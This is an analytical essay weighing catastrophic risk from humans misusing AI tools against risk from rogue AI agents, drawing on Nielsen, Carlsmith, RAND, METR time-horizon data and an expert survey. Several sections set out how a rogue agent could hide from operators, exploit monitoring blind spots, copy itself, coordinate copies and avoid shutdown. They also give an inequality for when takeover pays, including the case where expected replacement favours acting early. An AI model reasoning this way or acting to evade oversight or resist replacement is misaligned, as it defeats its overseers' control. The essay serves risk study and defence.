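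The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few of these people would carry out an attack. The work would take months, and the attacker might catch the disease and would struggle to aim it at a chosen group. But Amodei thinks it would be foolish to rely on this, because a single exception is enough. Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with over 10,000 recruits, some of them scientifically trained, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of its nerve gas to kill over four million people. Its attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 14. The case is good evidence that the motive exists, but also that a rich and determined group can have a deadly substance and still fail to kill on the scale it intended. Experiments on biological and chemical uplift are needed to determine how much AI advice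 would help such a group succeed.

Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. In a sceptical reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. This is a fair objection to claims that the world is already growing more vulnerable, but it is less relevant to a sudden discovery. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and he could not have learned otherwise from trends in conventional bombs.

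Nielsen's argument fails as an argument about human extinction if there are no recipes for ruin, or if even very capable AI cannot find them. AI could still help people commit smaller atrocities. Nielsen admits that people's intuitions about whether such recipes exist depend heavily on their training. He now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions.

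### People can supply the planning

A similar argument starts from Carlsmith's three conditions for a dangerous system: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A catastrophe may require all three, but the AI only has to supply the capability, because the people using it can supply the planning and awareness. People already make plans that last for years and understand what power is good for, and some of them want a great deal of it.

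The best-known story about a dangerous agent is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people. In a reworked version, the system is very good at organising production but doesn't strategise or anticipate that anyone might want to stop it. A person who wants power does this for it, breaking the scheme into steps the system can carry out, deciding when to act and when to lie low, hiding the operation from the authorities and then expanding it. As in the original, everyone else ends up dead or powerless.

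The original story is frightening because the goal is innocent and nobody wanted the outcome. The reworked version requires somebody who wants to dominate everyone else, because a factory manager who only wanted paperclips would stop long before that point. The example shows that people can supply the planning and awareness, but a harmless goal would not lead to catastrophe if people did the planning.

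The nearest historical parallel is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It became public in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. People spent years planning the attack and supplied the detailed knowledge of the plant that it required. The worm had no goals or strategic awareness, but it did have autonomy. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so its makers could not approve each step once it was inside. That autonomy makes Stuxnet less like a tool than like Knight Capital's trading software, although Stuxnet did what its makers intended.

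A critic might correctly say that agency is still necessary, because people who supply the planning form a system with agency when combined with the tool. But the tool itself doesn't need agency. A rifle is dangerous in its owner's hands even though it has no goals. Whether the person or the machine does the planning also matters in practice. Human plotters have to give instructions, move money and often recruit others, and police know how to look for these activities. Planning inside a model leaves fewer such traces, and preventing it is a technical problem as much as a legal one.

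Another objection is that a person can direct only so many systems at once. How much this matters depends on the harm. A fraudster has to deal with every victim, so the damage is roughly proportional to the number of operations, and human attention limits it. Someone who releases a contagious disease needs to succeed only once, because the disease then spreads by itself. Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons are somewhere in between. One person probably couldn't destroy hundreds of cities, but hundreds of people might each destroy one. The objection therefore narrows the claim to cases where the harm spreads by itself, a single use does enormous damage, or there are many attackers.

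### Catastrophic tools and dual use

*Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on a recipe being cheap. It argues that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI endangers humanity too because it will speed up their development and give more people access to them.

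One version of this view is that if AI leads to several dangerous inventions sooner, humanity has less time to prepare for each. A second is the vulnerable world hypothesis. A third is that powerful technologies make catastrophic accidents more likely, even if nobody means any harm.

The fourth version of the argument concerns projects that most people would refuse to join. Large projects have always needed many workers, and this has held back anyone planning a genocide, because some of those workers would refuse and others would try to stop it. If AI can do the work, a handful of people will be enough. This is a serious point, but it gives less support than it seems to the claim that a capable tool is dangerous enough. A tool that gives expert advice replaces the expert, but the attackers still need people to rent the building, mix the chemicals and drive the lorries. To replace those people,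 the AI would have to do much of the work itself, which would make it a human-directed agent.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also lists objections. One is that many technologies speed up progress, and AI may be no worse than the rest. Two more are that developing a catastrophic technology does not make its use highly likely, and that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

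Some people dismiss the argument as the old problem of dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nielsen agrees that the worry is about scientific ingenuity in general, which AI would accelerate. That means the danger is not new, but a familiar danger can be just as deadly. There are also reasons to think AI is an unusually difficult case. One AI system might help with biology, hacking and propaganda, whereas a nuclear weapon can only explode. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and models keep improving, so a rule written for last year's models may not suit this year's. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but knowledge has no scarce ingredient to control.

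### Harm without an attacker

A catastrophe might not need an attacker. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how separate harms from AI might combine into a catastrophe. The account rests on three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth; these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone; and the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

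The harms interact mainly by reducing society's ability to respond. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments. The rich also have less reason to act, because they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. Emergencies use up resources that other emergencies need. At the busiest times of the covid pandemic, British hospitals had little spare capacity. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost the National Health Service £92 million, and the same attack at the height of the pandemic would presumably have done more harm.

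Bales sees three ways this could end in catastrophe. A small group of people, companies or states could gain lasting control of everyone else. People could hand one decision after another to AI systems, because those who refused would lose to competitors, until the systems ran society in pursuit of poor targets such as economic output at any cost. Or AI agents might seize power from a society too weak to stop them.

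Only the first of these could come about mainly through tools. The second needs systems that decide without approval, and the third also needs systems with goals. Bales assumes that AI agents will become common, including as military drones and company bosses, and excludes only agents that seek unlimited resources. The account is therefore better evidence that a catastrophe can begin without a malicious person or a power-seeking AI than that tools are enough to cause one. Bales deliberately leaves out the ways AI could strengthen defences, and argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to study.

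### Defence and recovery

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will protect itself, as it has before, and will have the same AI to help. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and for every failure such as leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people solved. If this continues, a capable tool will not be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

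Nielsen answers that defence is slower than attack. An AI system might find a new threat in a day, while protection often requires whole societies to change their laws, buildings and habits. Nielsen again uses fire as the example. In 2014, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection, roughly five times the $55 billion it still lost to fire. People have had thousands of years to learn how to protect themselves from fire. One can read these figures more hopefully, since fire hasn't destroyed civilisation, but a threat a hundred times worse might arrive with much less warning.

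Defence can probably keep up with attack better in some fields than in others. Amodei thinks it has some hope of doing so in computer security. In biology, a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment take time to organise, so he expects much of the damage to happen before any response. Some precautions are available but not in use. In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. Compulsory screening of such orders would help against attackers whether or not they used AI, and it wouldn't depend on any model refusing to answer.

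Even a successful attack might leave enough people to rebuild. Killing 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, would cause more deaths than any disaster in history but would fall far short of extinction. This counts against the strongest version of the view, that a tool in human hands could be as bad as the loss of control that worries Bengio and colleagues. One reply is that a disease might kill 99% of people and leave the rest exposed to war and the collapse of basic services. Another is that the attacker may want to rule, and a group with permanent control over everyone else would have ended humanity's prospects without killing most people. Amodei notes that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. But machines could remove this limit only by acting for the dictator themselves, so permanent rule is easier to imagine with agents than with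 tools.

It would also be harder to recover from a rogue agent that resisted being stopped than from an epidemic, because the agent could plan against the survivors while they rebuilt.

### What agency could still add

If all four of Nielsen's steps are right, keeping AI systems as tools would not make the world safe, but turning them into agents could still make it more dangerous. In the invented example above, 100 million people had access to a catastrophic technology, 100 of them were willing to use it, and each had a 1% chance of success. Suppose agents that did the difficult steps for them raised that chance to 5%. The damage ceiling would be the same, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 63% to over 99%. This calculation doesn't include catastrophes that agents might cause without any of those people wanting them.

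Nielsen would not deny this, and explicitly rejects the summary that misuse is the danger and rogue AI is not. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes goes further, arguing that if one superintelligent system came to dominate the world, alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) would be the goal after all. Nielsen replies that alignment is worth having but is only one part of safety, and that companies will pay for it anyway because customers prefer well-behaved products.

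Nielsen advises people who want to reduce the danger to work on institutions and defences rather than alignment. In Nielsen's account, alignment research made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed, and that success sped up the race to superintelligence. The advice is right only if extra alignment work hastens the danger from capability more than it reduces the danger from agents, and Nielsen does not estimate either effect.

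## The view that an AI acting on its own faces more steps and needs more coordination

Some people think rogue AI agents are a smaller danger than people with AI tools, even if the agents are just as capable, because more things have to go right for an agent acting on its own. Someone planning to sabotage a power station with AI advice already has a motive, money and the ability to act physically. An agent attempting the same sabotage against its operators' wishes would start with none of these, and would have to deceive the people who could switch it off. Each extra requirement makes the worst outcome less likely, which lowers the expected damage, but doesn't change how bad that outcome could be.

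### What a rogue agent has to do for itself

An AI system acting on its own would first need the goal of attacking, which a terrorist already has. A system that developers have trained to be helpful would have to pick up a harmful goal through a fault in training, or conclude that its assigned goal required an attack. It would then have to hide this from its operators, who may log every command it runs, read its reasoning and examine the activity inside its neural network, a level of monitoring that few human conspirators face.

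An AI acting on its own would also need money and computing power. Large models run on expensive specialised chips, so to hide from its developer, the AI would have to steal chips or rent them without a legal identity. It would have to avoid being shut down by its developer or by the owners of the computers it had moved to. Unless it could do all the damage through software, it would need people or robots to handle materials. If one AI system was not enough, it would need others to cooperate without any of them reporting it.

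Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, drew up a similar list after studying whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked with an engineer and a mathematician, described the study in Scientific American in 2025. The team considered whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. They judged each route immensely challenging, though not quite impossible, and found none that could happen by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems behind the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to run the power stations.

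Extinction is a very demanding standard. The team concluded that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. These findings offer little reassurance about catastrophes short of extinction. A human attacker who wanted to kill everyone would also struggle to reach the last survivors, so part of the difficulty comes from the size of the task, not from AI. The difficulties specific to a rogue agent are acquiring the objective, recruiting people and then managing without them. The study also covers only three known threats, whereas Nielsen worries mostly about unknown ones.

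### Whether an attack would be worth attempting

Even a capable agent with a harmful goal might have good reason not to act on it. In 2024 Carlsmith set out the requirements for an AI to rationally choose to try to take over the world. They concern the AI's agency, the content of its goals and its incentives. The same analysis applies to smaller acts, such as resisting shutdown or copying itself to other computers.

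To attempt a takeover, an AI has to be agentic enough to make plans and choose between them. Its planning also has to drive what it does in the case at hand, so writing out a plan on request doesn't count. It has to stick to the plan for long enough, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym. It also has to consider a takeover as an option. Somebody sent to fetch coffee never thinks of seizing power to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if they did.

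To have a reason to take over, the AI has to care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough for the takeover to succeed and then be of use. A takeover would take too long to help an agent whose goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes.

A person who wants to commit an atrocity has usually met these requirements before asking an AI for advice. Training might not produce an AI that meets each of them. It is plausible that it would, though, because developers want assistants that plan, follow through and care about results.

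That leaves incentives, which in Carlsmith's account depend on five things: how well the AI would do by its best peaceful option, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (lying or killing, say), how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Let $S$ be the value of success after subtracting that dislike, $F$ the value of failure, $B$ the value of the best peaceful option and $p$ the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile, from the AI's point of view, only if

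$$pS + (1-p)F > B, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{B-F}{S-F}$$

With success worth 100, failure worth −50 and the peaceful option worth 60, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 73%. The threshold moves a lot when the figures change, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | Success | Failure | Peaceful option | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
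| Starting case | 100 | −50 | 60 | 73% |
| The AI can get more of what it wants lawfully | 100 | −50 | 80 | 87% |
| The AI strongly dislikes lying and doing harm | 70 | −50 | 60 | 92% |
| The AI expects its operators to replace it | 100 | −50 | −40 | 7% |

An agent that can earn money and spend it on its goals has much less reason to fight anyone. The last row is the worrying one, and it matches the fear, shared by Bengio and colleagues, that an agent facing replacement might act early even with poor odds of success. An agent that expected a rival AI system to seize power first would also have little to gain by waiting.

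This calculation matters little in the classic argument for expecting AI systems to seize power because, as Carlsmith points out, that argument assumes an AI so capable that it could take over very easily, almost certainly and in many different ways. If $p$ is close to 1, the badness of failure hardly matters, and with many routes available, the AI can probably find one that breaks none of its own rules. Carlsmith thinks the situation would be extremely scary if that assumption were right, but that much less follows if it is even somewhat wrong. Suppose an AI wants only to make one paperclip, and considers conquering the world so that it can check and recheck that the paperclip exists. If there were a 1% chance that it would fail and somebody would destroy the paperclip in response, the AI would do better not to try.

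The calculation assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well. An overconfident agent might put its chance of success at 80% when it was 5%. It would probably fail, but a failed takeover could still kill a great many people. The inequality helps predict whether an agent will attempt a takeover, but is much less useful for predicting how much harm the attempt would do.

### Multiplying the steps

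Suppose an attack takes ten steps for a person with an AI tool, and a rogue agent needs twenty more to hide, raise money, avoid shutdown and so on. If every step succeeds 90% of the time for both, independently of the others, the person succeeds $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the time. The agent succeeds $0.9^{30}$, or 4%, of the time, because it has more steps to complete.

This gives each step only one try. If the agent can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, a step fails one time in a thousand and all thirty succeed 97% of the time. The argument from extra steps therefore depends heavily on what happens after a failure. An agent can try another card if a payment doesn't go through, but it may have no second chance if its operators find the plan in its logs. If one failure in five exposes the whole scheme, the chance of completing thirty steps falls from 97% to 51%. Hiding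 and avoiding shutdown are the steps most particular to a rogue agent, and failure there also seems most likely to be final.

A planner with a choice of routes can fail at some of them and still succeed. With twenty entirely separate thirty-step routes, each with a 4% chance, at least one would work 58% of the time. But the routes probably wouldn't be separate, since most of them would begin with the same steps, such as getting out of the operators' sight. If all twenty routes shared their first ten steps, the chance would be 32%, and adding more routes could not raise it above 35%. This gives defenders a reason to concentrate on the steps the routes share.

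Detection adds up in a similar way. If each action has a chance $d$ of giving the agent away, it can take $n$ actions unnoticed with probability

$$(1-d)^n \approx e^{-nd}$$

If each action has a 0.01% chance of being noticed, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 90% for 1,000 actions and 37% for 10,000. Two hundred copies of an AI reach 10,000 actions after fifty each. Running many copies improves the odds that one breaks in somewhere, but it also gives operators more chances to notice. A person with a tool leaves fewer records for operators to notice, though buying chemicals or recruiting helpers may also draw attention.

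The chance of detection probably varies from action to action. If an agent finds a blind spot in a monitoring program, it might take thousands of actions with almost no risk of being detected. People may also notice a problem but fail to stop it in time, as Knight Capital's staff did. If an agent had already copied itself to computers its developer couldn't find, even a prompt response might not be enough, and shutting down the internet to catch it would be enormously costly.

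### How long a task agents can finish

One can compare this arithmetic with how agents do on long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

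$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $T$ is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time will complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. An agent succeeds at least 90% of the time only on tasks no longer than about a seventh of its time horizon, and at least 99% of the time only on tasks no longer than about a seventieth.

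Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure is very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and newer models have overtaken both. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continues for some abilities, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. An AI plotting against its operators would surely need this kind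 of judgement, because it would have no automatic way to check whether anybody was suspicious.

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in 2026, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. Hamilton's model adds an exponent $k$ to the formula, giving $2^{-(t/T)^k}$. A value of 1 means a constant failure rate, and recent models came out between 0.6 and 0.9. The difference is small on short tasks and gigantic on long ones. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two models predict:

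| Time a person would need | Success if the failure rate is constant | Success if it declines ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% |
| 1,000 hours | about 1 in 10²⁵ | about 1 in 19,000 |

A thousand hours is roughly six months of full-time work, a plausible length for a serious plot. A single agent with a 12-hour horizon would have almost no chance of finishing it on either model. But horizons are growing. METR originally found that they doubled every seven months, and Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months. If the trend lasted, horizons would grow from 12 hours to 1,000 in nearly four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. Difficulty may not rise evenly with task length, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute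 to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

It is hard to tell from such data whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them, while the other half are hard, and its chance is 50%. The agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict 24% success on four-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 36%, because the easy tasks raise the average. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates plotted against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

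Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps shared by the long and short versions. If this holds for other tasks, multiplying the success rates of separate steps overestimates a rogue agent's chance of completing a long plan, because each step is harder within such a plan. But much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read, so better handling of long inputs might remove it.

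Other measurements fit a constant chance of failure at each step better. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that success fell by a steady proportion with each added step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped abruptly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then failing. Where the drop is abrupt, a slightly better model might go from almost always failing at a given plot to reliably completing it, with little warning.

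No one was trying to catch the agent in any of these tests. Ord lists other ways in which METR's original tasks were easier than real work: a program could score them all, the agents didn't have to deal with other agents, and resources were plentiful. A rogue agent would have none of these advantages.

In METR's data, human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. They may be better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes, or the data may just combine results from stronger and weaker people. A person can also repair an agent's mistakes. An agent with a constant failure rate that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would, if left alone, succeed on 10% of 40-hour tasks. If somebody checked each hour's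 worth of work and had the agent redo any failed piece once, it would succeed on 88%. A rogue agent could check its own work, but it would have to recognise the mistakes it had just made.

### Getting other systems to cooperate

If 100 AI systems decide independently and each cooperates with probability 99%, all of them will cooperate only 37% of the time. This matters if a single refusal would ruin the plan, perhaps because the system that refuses also warns somebody. If the plan can survive up to ten refusals, enough systems will cooperate well over 99.99% of the time. A plan can tolerate systems that only refuse much more easily than systems that also warn somebody.

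Copies of one model may not decide independently. Because they have the same training, they might nearly always reach the same decision if they also receive similar information. In the extreme case, where their decisions always match, a hundred copies that each cooperate 99% of the time would all cooperate 99% of the time. They might not need to exchange messages, which operators could intercept. A human plotter can't recruit copies of themselves, so a rogue agent could find coordination easier than a person would.

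The same similarity would make the plot fail if the model was not inclined to join. If each copy has a 30% chance of cooperating and they all decide alike, they will all refuse 70% of the time. Developers can also test one copy in private, even thousands of times, and learn something about how the rest will behave. Systems from different developers are less alike and probably have different goals. A rogue agent would have to offer them a share of whatever it gained, which lowers the value of success in Carlsmith's inequality and raises the chance of success it would need to justify trying. The unauthorised attacks of 2026 provide some evidence of how readily agents cooperate in practice.

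### Easier routes

The long list of steps applies to an agent that starts with nothing and has to get everything in secret. A company might instead put an AI system in charge of its accounts, servers and staff because that was profitable. The system would then have money, computers and human help without doing anything suspicious. It could even have this control while officially being only an adviser, because few managers would risk their jobs by overruling a system whose advice had never been wrong.

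A rogue agent might also gain power gradually, without ever planning a takeover. It could seek slightly more computing power or slightly less supervision, and use each gain to get the next. Resources that grow by 1% a week double in about 70 weeks and grow thirteenfold in five years. Each act would look less alarming than an attack, and a failed attempt would set the agent back only a little. But such slow growth would also give operators years to notice it.

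The comparison also leaves out steps that only the human attacker faces. Someone misusing a tool has to think of the right questions, get past the model's refusals, word requests to avoid detection, and understand the answers. A capable rogue agent wouldn't have to get past its own refusals. It could also spend months earning money and recruiting followers, then guide them through work that none of them could do alone. The followers wouldn't have to know the purpose of the work. It might be easier for a rogue agent to make a weapon this way than for an incompetent terrorist to make one with a chatbot.

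These replies are strongest for very capable systems that people already trust with a lot. The extra steps still seem a serious obstacle for an agent that has to escape from a well-monitored laboratory, raise its own money and avoid anyone who might report it.

### Most of the extra steps come from lacking human backing

A rogue agent differs from a person using a tool in two ways. It acts for itself, and it has no human on its side. Nearly all the extra steps it faces come from the second difference.

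A human-directed agent gets its goal from the person running it, so nothing has to go wrong in training to produce one, although the person may have to get round the model's refusals. The agent doesn't have to hide from its operator, because the operator is the attacker. The operator pays for the computers, opens the bank accounts, collects the parcels and doesn't want to switch the agent off. If one agent is too slow, the operator can start ten more with the same instructions. In the invented example, this agent has the person's ten steps and a 35% chance of success, while the rogue agent has thirty steps and a 4% chance.

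An agent directed by a person still faces some difficulties. Long tasks are as hard for it as for a rogue agent, except that its operator can check the work. Victims can notice the attack, the police can arrest the operator, and a company that provides the model can close the operator's account, unless the operator is using a downloaded open model.

The extra steps are a good reason to think that a rogue agent is less likely to succeed at a large, deliberate attack than an equally capable agent with a human behind it. But they don't imply that a person would do less damage with an agent than with a tool. If anything, an agent that takes over some of the person's work should make an attack easier to complete.

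The argument also applies much less to accidents. An agent that deletes its employer's records by mistake already has access to them. It doesn't need money, accomplices or secrecy, and the damage may be complete before anyone tries to shut it down. The extra steps protect people from agents that have to plan and conceal a campaign, which is a small part of what can go wrong with an agent. A rogue agent could also gain human backing later, for example from a sympathiser or a government that wanted to use it, and it would then no longer need most of the extra steps.

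### What 272 experts estimated

If the extra steps were decisive, experts would probably consider deliberate misuse far more dangerous than AI systems pursuing their own goals. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could change their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

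| Risk | Chance of catastrophe on current practice | Chance with pragmatic safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

The experts gave a higher estimate for deliberate misuse than for AI pursuing its own goals, and when each named three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came up most often. But the gap between the two estimates is small, much smaller than the difference between 35% and 4%. The 95% interval for misuse runs from 15% to 27.5%, which includes the other estimate.

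One possible reason is that the experts think the extra steps are easier than the simple arithmetic implies. They may also have been thinking of harm that needs no plot. The category covers any system that acts against its users' aims, and one expert warned that many slightly misaligned agents could together cause billions in losses. Another possible reason is that the two estimates come from different, though overlapping, groups, because the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

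The survey is also poor evidence about agency. Its misuse category includes people who direct agents, and even autonomous weapons, so it doesn't separate tools from agents. Another category, dangerous capabilities, was rated at 21.5% and combined misuse, misalignment and accidents. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. If these biases inflated both estimates by a similar proportion, the percentages would be too high but their order wouldn't change. The experts also answered before the unauthorised attacks of 2026.

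## Whether people will give AI systems agency anyway

A rogue agent can skip most of the extra steps that would hold it back if a company gives it money, computers and staff. The risk therefore depends a lot on whether people give these resources to their most capable systems or keep those systems as tools.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI tools over AI agents. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be dangerous, for neglecting this distinction. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but isn't trying to get him anywhere. If he dislikes a route, he can ask for another.

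*Tools versus agents* gives Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then describes that action and its likely results to a person, whereas the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost any modern software, so they could almost always build the tool. He expected very advanced AI to work this way by default.

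Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a planning tool would be much harder to make safe than it sounds. It might output a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could require explanations that people understand, but the program would then have to select explanations by their effect on somebody's mind. If it scored answers by how happy the user ended up, it would favour answers that persuaded the user to take drugs.

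Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally stops at making suggestions. Computers reallocate their memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval, because getting human advice is usually more trouble than it is worth. He thought tools were far from obviously the right choice, though he didn't claim they were the wrong one.

Karnofsky's forecast was better than it looks now. The first general-purpose AI systems that millions of people used were chatbots, which gave people text to read, much as he described. But his forecast relied on programmers being able to replace "carry out the action" with "describe the action", and if they can do that, they can change it back just as easily.

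### Agents that learn better

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs for two reasons. Agents would earn more, because people want results rather than advice about how to get them. They would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own actions can choose what to learn from.

This advantage can be large. Suppose one of 1,000 components in a line is faulty, and a test at any point reveals whether the signal is still good there. Someone who picks each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, halve the search every time, and find the fault in at most 10 tests. If they had to choose all the tests in advance, they would need 999 to be sure of finding it. Gwern gives real cases of the same kind, such as medical trials that stop early because researchers look at results as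 they come in.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

The argument uses the word "agent" very broadly, though. Gwern counts a neural network's decision about which parts of a picture to examine closely as a kind of agency. A system could make many such choices without being able to send an email. Even the fault-finder only has to choose the next test, which a person or a very limited program could run. So Gwern gives good reasons to expect developers to build systems that make choices, but weaker reasons to expect that those systems must act on the world unsupervised.

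Carlsmith made incentives a separate premise of his 2021 argument about power-seeking. He estimated an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build systems with his three features once it was possible. These incentives have several sources, and a measure that removes one may not affect the others.

### Labour, speed, rivalry and recklessness

The most ordinary incentive to give AI systems agency is to save labour. A company that pays someone to approve every step of an agent's work saves much less than one that doesn't, and companies would want these savings even if they had no competitors. Making companies pay for the damage their agents do would help, because they would then have to weigh the damage against the savings. If dropping human approval saves a company $50,000 a year and causes $200,000 of expected damage to other people, the company will probably drop it unless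 it has to pay for the damage.

Speed matters because of rivals. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how far a whole process can speed up when only part of it does. If a person takes a share $h$ of the original time and a machine does the rest $s$ times faster than before, then

$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If human supervision takes half of a process's time, speeding up the rest can never make the process more than twice as fast. A ten-hour job might include one hour of human checking. If AI does the other nine hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours with the check and 0.9 without it, so dropping the check roughly halves the time. If AI is a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes with the check and 5 without it. The check is just as useful as before, but keeping it makes the job take about twelve times as long.

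Sometimes the person also makes the work worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. But chess players find out quickly whether the human is helping. A supervisor who is there to stop a once-in-a-decade disaster will look useless for nearly all of that time, so a company that judges supervisors by everyday results will tend to remove them too early.

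A rule that slowed every competitor equally would do little harm to any of them, since they mainly care about being faster than one another. Stock exchanges can impose such a rule on traders, but nobody can impose one on rival armed forces. Bengio and colleagues compare the race for powerful AI with the Cuban missile crisis, in which both sides risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. Gwern describes the US Air Force struggling to hire enough people to oversee its drones, and Pentagon papers that by 2019 were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would only audit afterwards. Compliance is also very hard to verify, because a drone that needs a human to approve each strike looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner can switch it from one to the other with a software update.

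The other incentives act on typical companies and governments, but a single incautious group with one capable model can build an agent even if everyone else has decided not to. Bengio and colleagues point out that some people would like more intelligent AI to replace humanity. Others think the danger is exaggerated. How much harm such a group could do depends on how its model compares with everyone else's. If the cautious majority have better systems and use them for defence, they might be able to contain one reckless agent.

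### Turning a question-answerer into an agent

Suppose a company sells a system that only answers questions, and a customer wants a newsletter to reach 10,000 subscribers. The customer writes a short program that sends the system a record of what has happened so far, along with the question "What should be done next to reach 10,000 subscribers?" The system recommends posting a sample issue on a particular forum. The program posts it, adds the forum's replies to the record and sends the question again. By repeating this a few hundred times, the customer is running an agent built from a system that only answers questions.

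This is almost the same as the agent loop in Codex. The program supplies the ability to act and the memory of what has happened, and the repeated question supplies the goal.

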